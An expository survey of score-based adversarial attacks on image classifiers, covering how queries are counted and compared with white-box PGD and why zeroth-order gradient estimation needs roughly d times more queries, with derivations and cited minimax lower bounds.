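# How many queries score-based adversarial attacks need, and how far they fall short of white-box attacks

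## Score-based and white-box attacks, and how queries are counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes a small change to a picture so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each input value changes. A score-based attacker can only send inputs to the model and read the score it returns for each class. Each input sent and scored counts as one query. The number of queries is the main constraint on a score-based attacker, because a commercial service may charge for them, limit their rate, or flag a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical images.

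Worst-case bounds on the number of queries a score-based attack needs grow with the number of values in the image, which can exceed 100,000. But *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) fooled three ordinary ImageNet classifiers with averages of 197, 73 and 31 queries per successful attack. Interpreting either kind of number, and comparing it with white-box results, requires careful definitions.

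### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every sample they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, made the same network err on only 5% of them. Few directions away from an image lead to a nearby adversarial example, so an attacker needs some information from the model to find one.

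Most work measures how small a perturbation is with one of two norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed, measured in the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, common for small colour images, lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps.

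The number of values in the input, d, matters throughout the subject, and three sizes recur:

- MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of digits: d = 784.
- CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes: d = 3,072.
- ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels in colour: d = 150,528.

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets do not convert at a fixed rate. Changing all d input values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. In their ImageNet experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which allows an ℓ2 length of about 19.4, and an ℓ2 budget of 5. The ℓ2 attacker therefore has to concentrate the change and usually has the harder task.

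Neither norm matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner claimed only that the norms were reasonable approximations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited but defend it, arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### The margin loss

An attacker needs a number that tells them how close they are to success. Let f_k(x) be the model's score for class k and let y be the correct class. The margin loss is

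m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x),

the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a classifier gives "cat" 5.1, "dog" 3.0 and everything else less, the margin on a picture of a cat is 2.1. The attacker pushes it down, and once it drops below zero the classifier has changed its answer.

Models return scores either as logits, the raw outputs of the last layer, or as probabilities. The softmax function computes the probabilities by exponentiating each logit z_k and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. In principle, the form makes little difference for the margin, because the sum cancels when one subtracts logarithms. This gives log p_y − log p_k = z_y − z_k, so an attacker who receives unrounded probabilities can recover the margin between logits exactly.

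### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. It usually increases the cross-entropy loss L, which for a single image is −log p_y, though it can equally well decrease the margin. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

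xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ L holds one number for each of the d input values. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then clips each value to stay within ε of the original image and between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction take a value from its original level to the edge of its allowed range. The attacker often starts from a random point within that range and may restart many times. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

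Each step of a white-box attack takes one forward pass, which computes the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass computes all d partial derivatives for about as much work as the forward pass, whether d is 784 or 150,528. A score query on CIFAR-10 returns only ten numbers, and the white-box attacker's advantage comes from this difference in information per step.

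Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do significantly better than PGD. In one of the experiments behind this conjecture, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They noted that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

### What a score-based attacker has

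*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting models from these attacks, defines an attack as starting from a correctly classified image, with a query budget n and a perturbation budget. The attacker must find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget using at most n queries, and may choose each query based on all earlier answers.

With label-only access, also called decision-based or hard-label access, the model returns only the predicted class, so the attacker can't tell when a change lowers the margin without bringing it below zero. Score-based attacks can detect and build on each of these partial gains, which is why *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes them as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

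Real interfaces also fall between the two. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, treats services that return scores for only the top few classes as a separate setting. It also points out that queries are not always limited, since a company may ship a model inside an encrypted hardware enclave on the customer's own machine, where the customer can query it as often as they like without seeing the weights.

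### Four ways of reporting a result

Most papers on score-based attacks report a success rate at a query cap, commonly 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack produces an error within both the cap and ε. Any wrong class normally counts as success. Forcing a particular wrong class takes many more queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that the score-based attack SimBA-DCT needs a median of 582 queries to produce any error and 4,854 to produce a chosen one.

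Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 95% of clean images right and an attack succeeds on 80% of those, robust accuracy is 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of white-box attacks, instead computes the success rate over all images and counts initial mistakes as successes, so the two figures add up to 100% and the same attack would score 81%. Under either convention, robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack could only lower it.

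Other studies set no fixed perturbation budget and report the minimum perturbation, the smallest change the attack found for each image, as a mean or median over images. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. It does not show how the attack performs on the harder half of the images, and it cannot be compared with another paper's success rate at ε = 8/255.

Papers usually report query counts as a mean and a median over successful attacks only. The distribution has a long right tail. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a mean of 73 queries but a median of 11 for the ImageNet model ResNet-50, because a few hard images take hundreds or thousands of queries. The SimBA paper prefers the median for this reason. Counting only successful attacks is a worse problem, because an attack that gives up on the hard images leaves the queries it spent on them out of its average.

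Take ten invented images and two invented attacks, A and B, with a cap of 10,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, images 1 to 6 | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 |
| Queries, images 7 to 10 | fails on all four | 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Mean over successes | 350 | 2,105 |
| Median over successes | 350 | 275 |
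| Mean over images both attacks fool | 350 | 175 |
| Mean, each failure counted as 10,000 | 4,210 | 2,105 |

Attack B needs half as many queries as A on every image that A can fool, and it fools four more images. Yet its mean query count over successes is six times A's. B's results also depend on the query cap. With a cap of 1,000, B would have a success rate of 60% and a mean of 175 queries. Raising the cap to 10,000 increases its success rate but multiplies the mean by twelve.

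Published tables show the same effect. Against the ImageNet model Inception v3, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a cap of 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack, a random-search method, averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages on images that all the attacks in their comparison had fooled, SimBA-DCT needed 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of roughly 3,970 and 1,730. The medians over successes, 564 and 385, ranked the two attacks correctly, as in the invented example, but such medians are not guaranteed to do so. A median over all images, with failures placed above the cap, is safer and remains well defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them.

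### What counts as one query

Papers also use different units. One iteration of a score-based attack may use several queries. SimBA tries up to two candidate changes at each step, and attacks that estimate a gradient may send dozens of inputs before taking a step. A batch of 50 inputs is 50 queries, even if the hardware processes them together. Restarts also multiply the count. In one test on MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per run and 50 restarts, or up to a million queries for an image that resists every run. That budget is reasonable for measuring robustness, but it is little guide to how many queries an outsider could make.

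White-box query counts also depend on what a paper counts as a query. Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, so their budget of 2,000 queries allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* counts one query per PGD step. A forward pass yields exactly what a query returns, so the least ambiguous way to describe a step is as one query plus one backward pass. Small differences in how an attack uses its budget can also matter a good deal. Cinà and colleagues found that one software library's version of a PGD variant performed poorly because it defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget early. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), their score for the attack's closeness to the best known result fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

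### Why white-box access includes score access

Suppose a score-based attack fools a model on some image after 800 queries. Someone who holds the weights can run the same attack on their own copy, computing the scores for each input with a forward pass. These scores match what the remote model would have returned, so if they also reuse the same random numbers, the attack chooses the same 800 inputs. They end with the same adversarial example, at the same ε, after 800 forward passes and no backward passes. Any image that falls to a score-based attack therefore also falls to a white-box attack that uses one forward pass per query, and the best possible white-box attacker does at least as well as the best possible score-based one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box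 one.

The argument assumes that the private copy behaves like the deployed model. If a defence draws fresh randomness for each query, an attacker who knows the distribution can sample from it too, and their simulated attack succeeds equally often on average. But if the randomness is fixed and secret, queries to the live system might reveal something that the copy lacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defender who adds the same random vector to every output. An attacker who knows the rest of the model can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Letting the white-box attacker query the live system too, as any customer could, gives them access to the same information.

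The guarantee covers only ideal attackers, and PGD is one particular algorithm. It follows the local gradient and ignores the scores elsewhere in the allowed region, so a score-based attack can succeed on an image where PGD fails. More information also does not automatically produce a better algorithm. Suya and colleagues adapted existing attacks to interfaces that return the top few scores. Their attacks beat all earlier methods for that setting but still fell short of the best label-only attacks, which receive strictly less information. An ideal attacker would have ignored the extra scores and run the label-only method.

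Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient-based ones almost always, both on average and image by image. They take a reversal as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. They also recommend combining attacks per image. If PGD fools a model on seven images out of ten and a score-based attack fools it on six, with five in common, a white-box attacker who runs both succeeds on eight, so robust accuracy is 20% rather than the 30% that PGD alone would suggest. AutoAttack, a widely used white-box evaluation, combines attacks this way. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) lists its four components as two variants of PGD, the gradient-based attack FAB, and the score-based Square Attack.

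## Estimating a gradient from scores, and why the cost grows with dimension

The most direct way to use scores is to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute and then run PGD with that estimate. Let f be the number the attacker wants to lower, usually the margin loss, and let g = ∇f(x) be its gradient at the current input x. The scores from one query give one value of f, so the attacker must infer the d entries of g from differences between values. Zeroth-order optimization, the study of optimization from function values alone, gives the first theoretical estimate of how many queries an attack should need.

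### One input value at a time

Raising input value i by a small amount μ changes f by about μgᵢ. The central difference also lowers the value by μ and compares the two results:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x − μeᵢ) ) / 2μ,

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each entry takes two queries, so the whole gradient takes 2d queries: 1,568 on MNIST, 6,144 on CIFAR-10 and 301,056 on ImageNet.

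The forward difference compares f(x + μeᵢ) with f(x) instead. One query for f(x) serves all d entries, which reduces the total to d + 1 queries but increases the error. For f(t) = t² at t = 1, where the true slope is 2, the forward difference with μ = 0.1 gives 2.1 and the central difference gives exactly 2. If f is smooth enough, the forward error shrinks in proportion to μ and the central error in proportion to μ².

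An attacker who stops after 50 input values knows 50 entries of the gradient and nothing about the rest.

### Random directions

A different estimator moves all the input values at once. The attacker draws a vector u of d independent standard normal numbers and computes

ĝ = ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ · u.

The estimate points along u if f rises in that direction and opposite to u if f falls, and its length grows with how fast f changes. Each estimate takes two queries, whatever the dimension d.

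For small μ, the estimate is close to the gradient on average. The change in f is close to μ⟨g, u⟩, where ⟨g, u⟩ is the sum of the products gᵢuᵢ, so entry j of the estimate is close to the sum of gᵢuᵢuⱼ over all i. Over many draws of u, uᵢuⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of entry j is close to gⱼ.

When μ is not negligible, the mean of ĝ is exactly the gradient of f_μ, a slightly blurred version of f. The value f_μ(x) is the average of f(x + μu) over all Gaussian draws of u. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) treat this as the central change of perspective from older methods, which followed an approximate gradient of f itself. They add that black-box attacks on neural networks rely on the same two-point estimators.

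### How large the noise is

A single estimate can be far from its average. Its expected squared length, the second moment, measures how far. For small μ it is E[⟨g, u⟩²‖u‖²], where E denotes the average over draws of u. The normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so one can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. Then ⟨g, u⟩ = ‖g‖u₁, and

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² ( E[u₁⁴] + Σᵢ≥₂ E[u₁²]E[uᵢ²] ) = ‖g‖² (3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)‖g‖².

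The fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3, and each of the other d − 1 terms contributes 1, for a total of d + 2. The estimate is therefore typically about √(d + 2) times as long as the gradient, or 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet. Its component along g averages ‖g‖, and the rest is noise spread over the d − 1 directions perpendicular to g.

Published constants differ slightly, but the difference is irrelevant at image sizes. Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) proved an upper bound of d + 4 instead of d + 2. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) gives d for Gaussian directions, which is slightly too low. The value d is exact when the attacker draws u uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, because then ‖u‖² always equals d.

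Averaging the estimates from q independent directions reduces the noise. It costs q + 1 queries, since all the differences share f(x). The component of the average along g still has mean ‖g‖. The noise in the other d − 1 directions has expected squared length ‖g‖²(d − 1)/q, and the component along g fluctuates with variance 2‖g‖²/q. Adding these up gives

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² ( 1 + (d + 1)/q ) = ‖g‖² (q + d + 1)/q.

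Dividing the mean component along g by the typical length gives the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

cos θ ≈ √( q / (q + d + 1) ).

The cosine is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular. The formula is approximate because it divides an average by a root mean square. The mean of the squared cosine is exactly q/(q + d − 1), which is practically the same number here.

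| | Cosine, q = 50 | Cosine, q = 1,000 | Cosine, q = 10,000 | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, d = 784 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 262 |
| CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1,024 |
| ImageNet, d = 150,528 | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.25 | 50,176 |

With 50 directions on ImageNet, the estimate is about 89 degrees from the true gradient. Even if the attacker uses a full budget of 10,000 queries on one estimate, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only 0.25.

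Making the q directions orthogonal helps only when q is a sizeable fraction of d. The estimate is the projection of the gradient g onto the space the directions span, and its typical cosine similarity to g is √(q/d). At q = d, orthogonal directions recover the gradient exactly, whereas independent Gaussian directions reach a cosine similarity of about 0.71. At q = 50 on ImageNet, both choices give nearly the same cosine similarity.

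PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the noise affects the signs just as badly. The noise in each entry of the averaged estimate has a standard deviation of about ‖g‖/√q, while a typical entry of g has size ‖g‖/√d. With 50 directions on ImageNet, the noise is about 55 times the size of a typical entry, so the estimated sign is right only about 50.7% of the time. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, a small step along the estimated signs lowers f by about √(q/d) times as much as a step along the true signs, or 1.8% as much here.

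### Choosing the width of the trial step

These calculations assume that the trial step μ can be as small as necessary, but a real attacker's choice is limited. A very small step changes the score by less than the precision of the model's output. Over a large step, the score's curvature makes the measured slope differ from the slope at x.

Call f L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. (L is a constant here, not the loss in the PGD formula.) After a trial step of length h, the value of an L-smooth function differs from its straight-line prediction by at most Lh²/2. Dividing by h gives an error in the measured slope of at most Lh/2. If rounding shifts each score by up to δ, the two scores in a forward difference add an error of up to 2δ/h. The total,

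Lh/2 + 2δ/h,

is smallest at h = 2√(δ/L), where it equals 2√(δL).

This compromise gets harder as the dimension grows, because the slope along one coordinate, or along a random direction of unit length, is typically only ‖g‖/√d. With L = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, that is 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 on ImageNet. If a service rounds its scores to four decimals, then δ = 0.00005, and the best trial step has length 0.014 and a worst-case slope error of 0.014. This error is slightly less than the typical slope on CIFAR-10 but more than five times the typical slope on ImageNet. The worst case is pessimistic, since errors partly cancel when the attacker averages over many directions, and central differences remove most of the curvature error and so allow a longer step. But precision that is adequate at d = 3,072 may be inadequate at d = 150,528, even if the defender adds no noise.

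The theory of convex functions, those shaped like a bowl so that every local minimum is a global one, calls for very small widths. Nesterov shows that the smoothed gradient differs from the true one by at most (μ/2)L(d + 3)^(3/2). To bring a smooth convex function within a target accuracy τ of its minimum, his analysis sets μ to at most

5/(3(d + 4)) · √( τ/(2L) ).

The resulting trial steps have an average length of order √(τ/(dL)), which he considers moderate, but his analysis leaves out rounding. With τ = 0.1 and L = ‖g‖ = 1 on ImageNet, the bound on μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the trial step changes the score by about the same amount. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so a logit of that size would move by two or three times that spacing. An attacker on large images therefore has to use a wider step than the theorem allows and accept some bias.

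### Why the steps must shrink

Noise in the estimate matters because it limits how far the attacker can safely move. Suppose the attacker takes a step of size η against the estimate, from x to x − ηĝ. For an L-smooth function,

f(x − ηĝ) ≤ f(x) − η⟨g, ĝ⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖ĝ‖².

The second term on the right is the expected gain, and the third is the most that curvature can reduce it. Ghadimi and Lan also base their analysis on this descent inequality, and their results for nonconvex functions appear below. With the exact gradient, ĝ = g, the right-hand side is smallest at η = 1/L, which guarantees a decrease of at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

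With one Gaussian direction, ⟨g, ĝ⟩ still averages ‖g‖², but ‖ĝ‖² averages (d + 2)‖g‖². On average, therefore,

E[f(x − ηĝ)] ≤ f(x) − η‖g‖² ( 1 − Lη(d + 2)/2 ).

The bracket is positive only when η is below 2/(L(d + 2)). The best choice is η = 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees a decrease of ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)). Both the step and the guaranteed decrease are d + 2 times smaller than with the exact gradient. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for fine-tuning language models on private data without computing gradients, has a similar limit. Its analysis of a basic version of the method requires a step below 1/(2Ld).

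An attacker who ignores the step-size limit can make the function grow instead of shrink, as the quadratic f(x) = (L/2)‖x‖² shows. Its gradient is Lx, so one exact gradient step with η = 1/L reaches the minimum at zero. The same step size with a one-direction estimate gives an expected value of (d + 1)f(x), so on ImageNet the function grows about 150,000-fold on average. With η = 1/(L(d + 2)), the expected value shrinks by a fraction 1/(d + 2) per step, which is reliable but extremely slow.

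Averaging over q directions doesn't avoid the cost. The second moment falls to ‖g‖²(q + d + 1)/q, so the best guaranteed decrease becomes

‖g‖²/(2L) · q/(q + d + 1),

which is the exact-gradient decrease multiplied by the squared cosine. Matching one exact step takes about (q + d + 1)/q steps of q + 1 queries each. On ImageNet that comes to 301,060 queries with one direction per step and 153,591 with 50. Forward differences on every coordinate take 150,529 queries for one nearly exact step. The attacker can take many poor steps or a few good ones, and either way pays between d and 2d queries for the guaranteed progress of a single gradient step.

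### Query counts for general functions

Nesterov turned this argument into complete guarantees, and Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the journal version under the same title. For a smooth convex function with a minimum at distance R from the starting point, gradient descent needs on the order of LR²/τ steps to come within τ of the minimum value. Nesterov's random-direction method, with step size 1/(4(d + 4)L), needs on the order of dLR²/τ steps.

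Nesterov also checked the factor of d numerically, on a quadratic function that researchers use to prove how slow gradient methods can be. To reach a relative accuracy of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, gradient descent took 7,654 iterations. With exact directional derivatives, the random-direction method took an average of 31,055 blocks of d iterations over 20 runs (range 30,883 to 31,178). That is about 4d iterations for each gradient step, as the theory predicted. Finite differences did as well, with 31,058 blocks. He attributes the extra factor of four to the small step size that the theory required.

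A faster version of gradient descent, which carries momentum from one step to the next, needs on the order of √(LR²/τ) steps, and its random-direction counterpart needs on the order of d√(LR²/τ). Gasnikov and colleagues warn that this dependence on dimension is often misread. The error after k steps is of order d²LR²/k², and the dimension appears to the first power only after solving for k.

Duchi and colleagues studied a noisier setting, in which each value of f comes from a random sample but the method can evaluate f at two points using the same sample. If M bounds the root-mean-square length of the sampled gradients, an ordinary stochastic gradient method has an error of order RM/√k after k steps. With two function values per step instead of a gradient, the error is of order RM√d/√k. Earlier analyses had put the added factor at d instead of √d. Because the error falls as 1/√k, offsetting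 the factor of √d takes d times as many steps. With m random directions per step, the factor becomes √(1 + d/m). It approaches 1 only when m is comparable to d, which means using enough queries per step to reconstruct the gradient.

Convexity is a poor description of a classifier's margin, and without it an optimizer is generally guaranteed only to find a point where the gradient is small. By the descent inequality, each step with one direction lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)) on average, and the total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting value and the lowest value of f. The gradient norm must therefore fall to τ within about 2L(d + 2)Δ/τ² steps, compared with 2LΔ/τ² for gradient descent. Nesterov obtained the same order, d/τ², with exact values.

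Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, extended the guarantee to function values that vary randomly around the truth. They needed on the order of d/τ⁴ steps, against 1/τ⁴ for stochastic gradients. They presented this as the first such result for nonconvex functions with noisy values, a setting that describes a defended model with randomized scores better than it does an ordinary classifier. (Their paper uses a symbol for the squared gradient norm, so the exponents there are half as large.)

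These guarantees don't ensure that an attack succeeds. A point with a small gradient may still have a positive margin, meaning the model classifies it correctly. The guarantees also apply to an unconstrained search, while an attacker has to stay inside the perturbation budget and often ends up on its boundary, where the gradient need not be small.

### Functions with kinks, and other geometries

Many classifiers use the ReLU function, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so their scores are piecewise linear and have kinks. A function with kinks is not L-smooth, but it can still be Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most M times the distance moved. The simple estimator can behave much worse on such functions than on smooth ones.

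The graph of f(x) = M‖x‖ is a cone with its tip at x = 0. At the tip, every direction u gives the difference f(μu) − f(0) = Mμ‖u‖, so the gradient estimate is M‖u‖u, which has length about Md and points in a completely random direction. Its second moment grows as d², so Nesterov's guarantee for convex Lipschitz functions needs on the order of d²M²R²/τ² steps with differences of values, but only dM²R²/τ² with exact directional derivatives.

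Duchi and colleagues nearly closed this gap by moving to a random point near x, then measuring the difference over a much shorter distance from there. The first move makes the short step unlikely to start at a kink, which reduces the query count to order d log d. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a cleaner solution, which uses the symmetric difference f(x + μe) − f(x − μe) along a direction e drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. At the tip of the cone, the two values are equal, so the estimate is exactly zero. More generally, a Lipschitz function on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant over most of it, so the difference is usually small. The second moment therefore grows only in proportion to d, and the query count grows in proportion to dM²R²/τ².

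*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) proposes another estimator, which uses both exponential and Gaussian random numbers. The preprint claims better moment bounds and a weaker dependence on dimension. Lipschitz problems leave room for improvement, since simple estimators there have a second moment of order d². For smooth convex functions with exact values and Euclidean distances, Gasnikov and colleagues report that the query count of accelerated methods is already optimal up to a constant over a wide range of accuracies, so a new estimator could improve only the constant there.

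How fast the error grows with dimension also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the search region is an ℓ1 ball of radius R, and M bounds the largest entry of the gradient rather than its length. Mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that suits such regions, has an error proportional to √(log d)/√k when it uses gradients. The version that Duchi and colleagues built from function values has an error proportional to √(d log d)/√k. At d = 150,528, taking the logarithm of 2d as they do, the two dimension factors are about 3.6 and 1,380. The ratio is still √d, but the error with gradients hardly depends on dimension, and Duchi and colleagues call their own method's dependence much worse.

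Gasnikov and colleagues give a more favourable result for an ℓ1 ball when the assumptions limit Euclidean lengths instead. For smooth functions, the factor in the accelerated count falls from d to about √d because they measure the estimator's noise by its largest entry. A Gaussian vector with 150,528 entries has a length of about 388, but its largest entry is only about 5. The two results are compatible because a gradient whose entries all equal M has length M√d, which the Euclidean assumption rules out once d is large.

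Neither result covers the usual ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so R² can be as large as ε²d. Substituting this into dLR²/τ gives d²Lε²/τ. The same substitution turns gradient descent's count, LR²/τ, into dLε²/τ, so the ratio between the two is still d.

The table collects the main counts, with constant factors omitted and noise-dependent factors left out of the last row.

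| Function and available values | Goal | With gradients | With function values | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex, exact | Within τ of the minimum | LR²/τ | dLR²/τ | Nesterov |
| Smooth convex, exact, accelerated | Within τ of the minimum | √(LR²/τ) | d√(LR²/τ) | Nesterov |
| Smooth convex, two values per random sample | Within τ of the minimum | M²R²/τ² | dM²R²/τ² | Duchi and colleagues |
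| Lipschitz convex, exact | Within τ of the minimum | M²R²/τ² | dM²R²/τ² | Gasnikov and colleagues |
| Smooth nonconvex, exact | Gradient norm τ | LΔ/τ² | dLΔ/τ² | Nesterov |
| Smooth nonconvex, noisy | Gradient norm τ | 1/τ⁴ | d/τ⁴ | Ghadimi and Lan |

In each row, methods that use function values need d times as many queries as methods that use gradients. These are upper bounds, which describe what particular methods achieve on the worst function in a class. Gasnikov and colleagues caution that "exactly a factor of d" means little without specifying how many points the method may evaluate per sample, whether the values are noisy, and how distance is measured.

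### What imitating PGD would cost

The white-box attacker in a typical evaluation might run 100 steps of PGD. A score-based attacker who copies every step on ImageNet with central differences needs 301,056 queries per gradient, and 100 gradients take

100 × 2 × 150,528 = 30,105,600 queries.

At 1,000 queries per second, attacking a single image would take more than eight hours. The common cap of 10,000 queries per image covers about 3% of the queries needed to estimate the first gradient. The same calculation gives 614,400 queries on CIFAR-10 and 156,800 on MNIST.

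Estimators that use fewer queries per step reduce these totals by at most about half. Forward differences lower the ImageNet total to about 15.1 million queries. An attacker who uses 50 random directions per step needs only 5,100 queries for 100 steps, but each estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.018 with the true gradient, and each step guarantees about 1/3,000 as much progress as an exact step. Matching the progress guaranteed by 100 exact steps would take about 301,000 steps and 15.4 million queries.

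Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per success on ResNet-50, about 400,000 times fewer than the 30 million predicted here. The two numbers measure different things, since 100 steps of PGD keep increasing the loss over the whole run, while Square Attack stopped at the first misclassification and its average excludes failures. But these differences cannot plausibly explain a factor of 400,000 by themselves. The 30 million figure also assumes that the attacker needs accurate gradients, and the bounds behind it assume that f could be any function in its class.

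A similar mismatch appears in the fine-tuning of language models. Gasnikov and colleagues discuss MeZO, a method that adjusts around a billion weights using only forward passes. The worst-case bound implies a slowdown by a similar factor, yet the method works in practice. They hypothesize that the actual slowdown depends on an effective dimension far below the number of weights, but stress that this does not follow from the theorem.

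## Whether any score-only optimizer can avoid the factor of d

The query counts derived so far are for particular methods, and another method might need fewer. Only a lower bound that holds for every possible method can rule that out.

### What a minimax lower bound claims

Fix a class of functions and a budget of T queries. For each algorithm, some function in the class makes its expected error largest. The minimax error is the smallest such worst-case error that any algorithm can reach:

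min over algorithms of max over f of E[ f(x̂) − min f ],

where x̂ is the point the algorithm returns. The query complexity is the smallest T at which the minimax error falls to the target accuracy τ.

To prove an upper bound, it is enough to find one algorithm that works on every function in the class. A lower bound requires showing that every algorithm fails on at least one function, which may differ between algorithms. No single function is hard for every algorithm, since some algorithm outputs its minimizer without making any queries, so the difficulty comes from not knowing in advance which function in the class must be minimized.

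Most proofs therefore construct many functions that look almost alike but have their minima in different directions. They show that a near-optimal output would identify the function, then bound how much each answer reveals about the direction of its minimum, which gives a minimum number of queries.

### Noisy values

Duchi and colleagues hide a vector v whose d entries are each +1 or −1. Each random sample is a vector X whose entries are independent and normal, with mean avᵢ in position i. The algorithm receives values of ⟨X, x⟩ and must minimize their average over X, f_v(x) = a⟨v, x⟩. Over a ball of radius R, the minimum lies at −Rv/√d, and each entry of the output with the wrong sign raises the value by at least aR/(2√d) above the minimum. An algorithm that gets close to the minimum must therefore have found most of the signs of v.

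A gradient would return all d entries of X. Two function values from the same sample return only two weighted sums of those entries, so on average they carry about 2/d as much information about the signs. If M bounds the root-mean-square length of the sampled gradients, the error after T such pairs is at least

(MR/24) · min(√d, √T)/√T.

The lower bound on the error stays at MR/24 up to T = d, then falls as √(d/T), so reaching an accuracy of τ takes on the order of dM²R²/τ² pairs. For smooth functions, the random-direction method already described matches this up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, with τ equal to 1% of MR, the bound is about 53,000 pairs.

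Duchi and colleagues add that the factor of d means no extra computation if computing one entry of a gradient takes as much work as computing one function value. For a neural network, the backward pass computes each entry with far less work.

The pairs help because both values share the same noise, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts them. Duchi and colleagues show that if every value comes from a fresh sample, the number of queries needed for Lipschitz convex functions rises to order d²/τ².

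Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, also assumed fresh noise but studied much easier functions, which are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The error on such functions falls as 1/T with noisy gradients, but with noisy values it cannot fall faster than order √(dσ²/T), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

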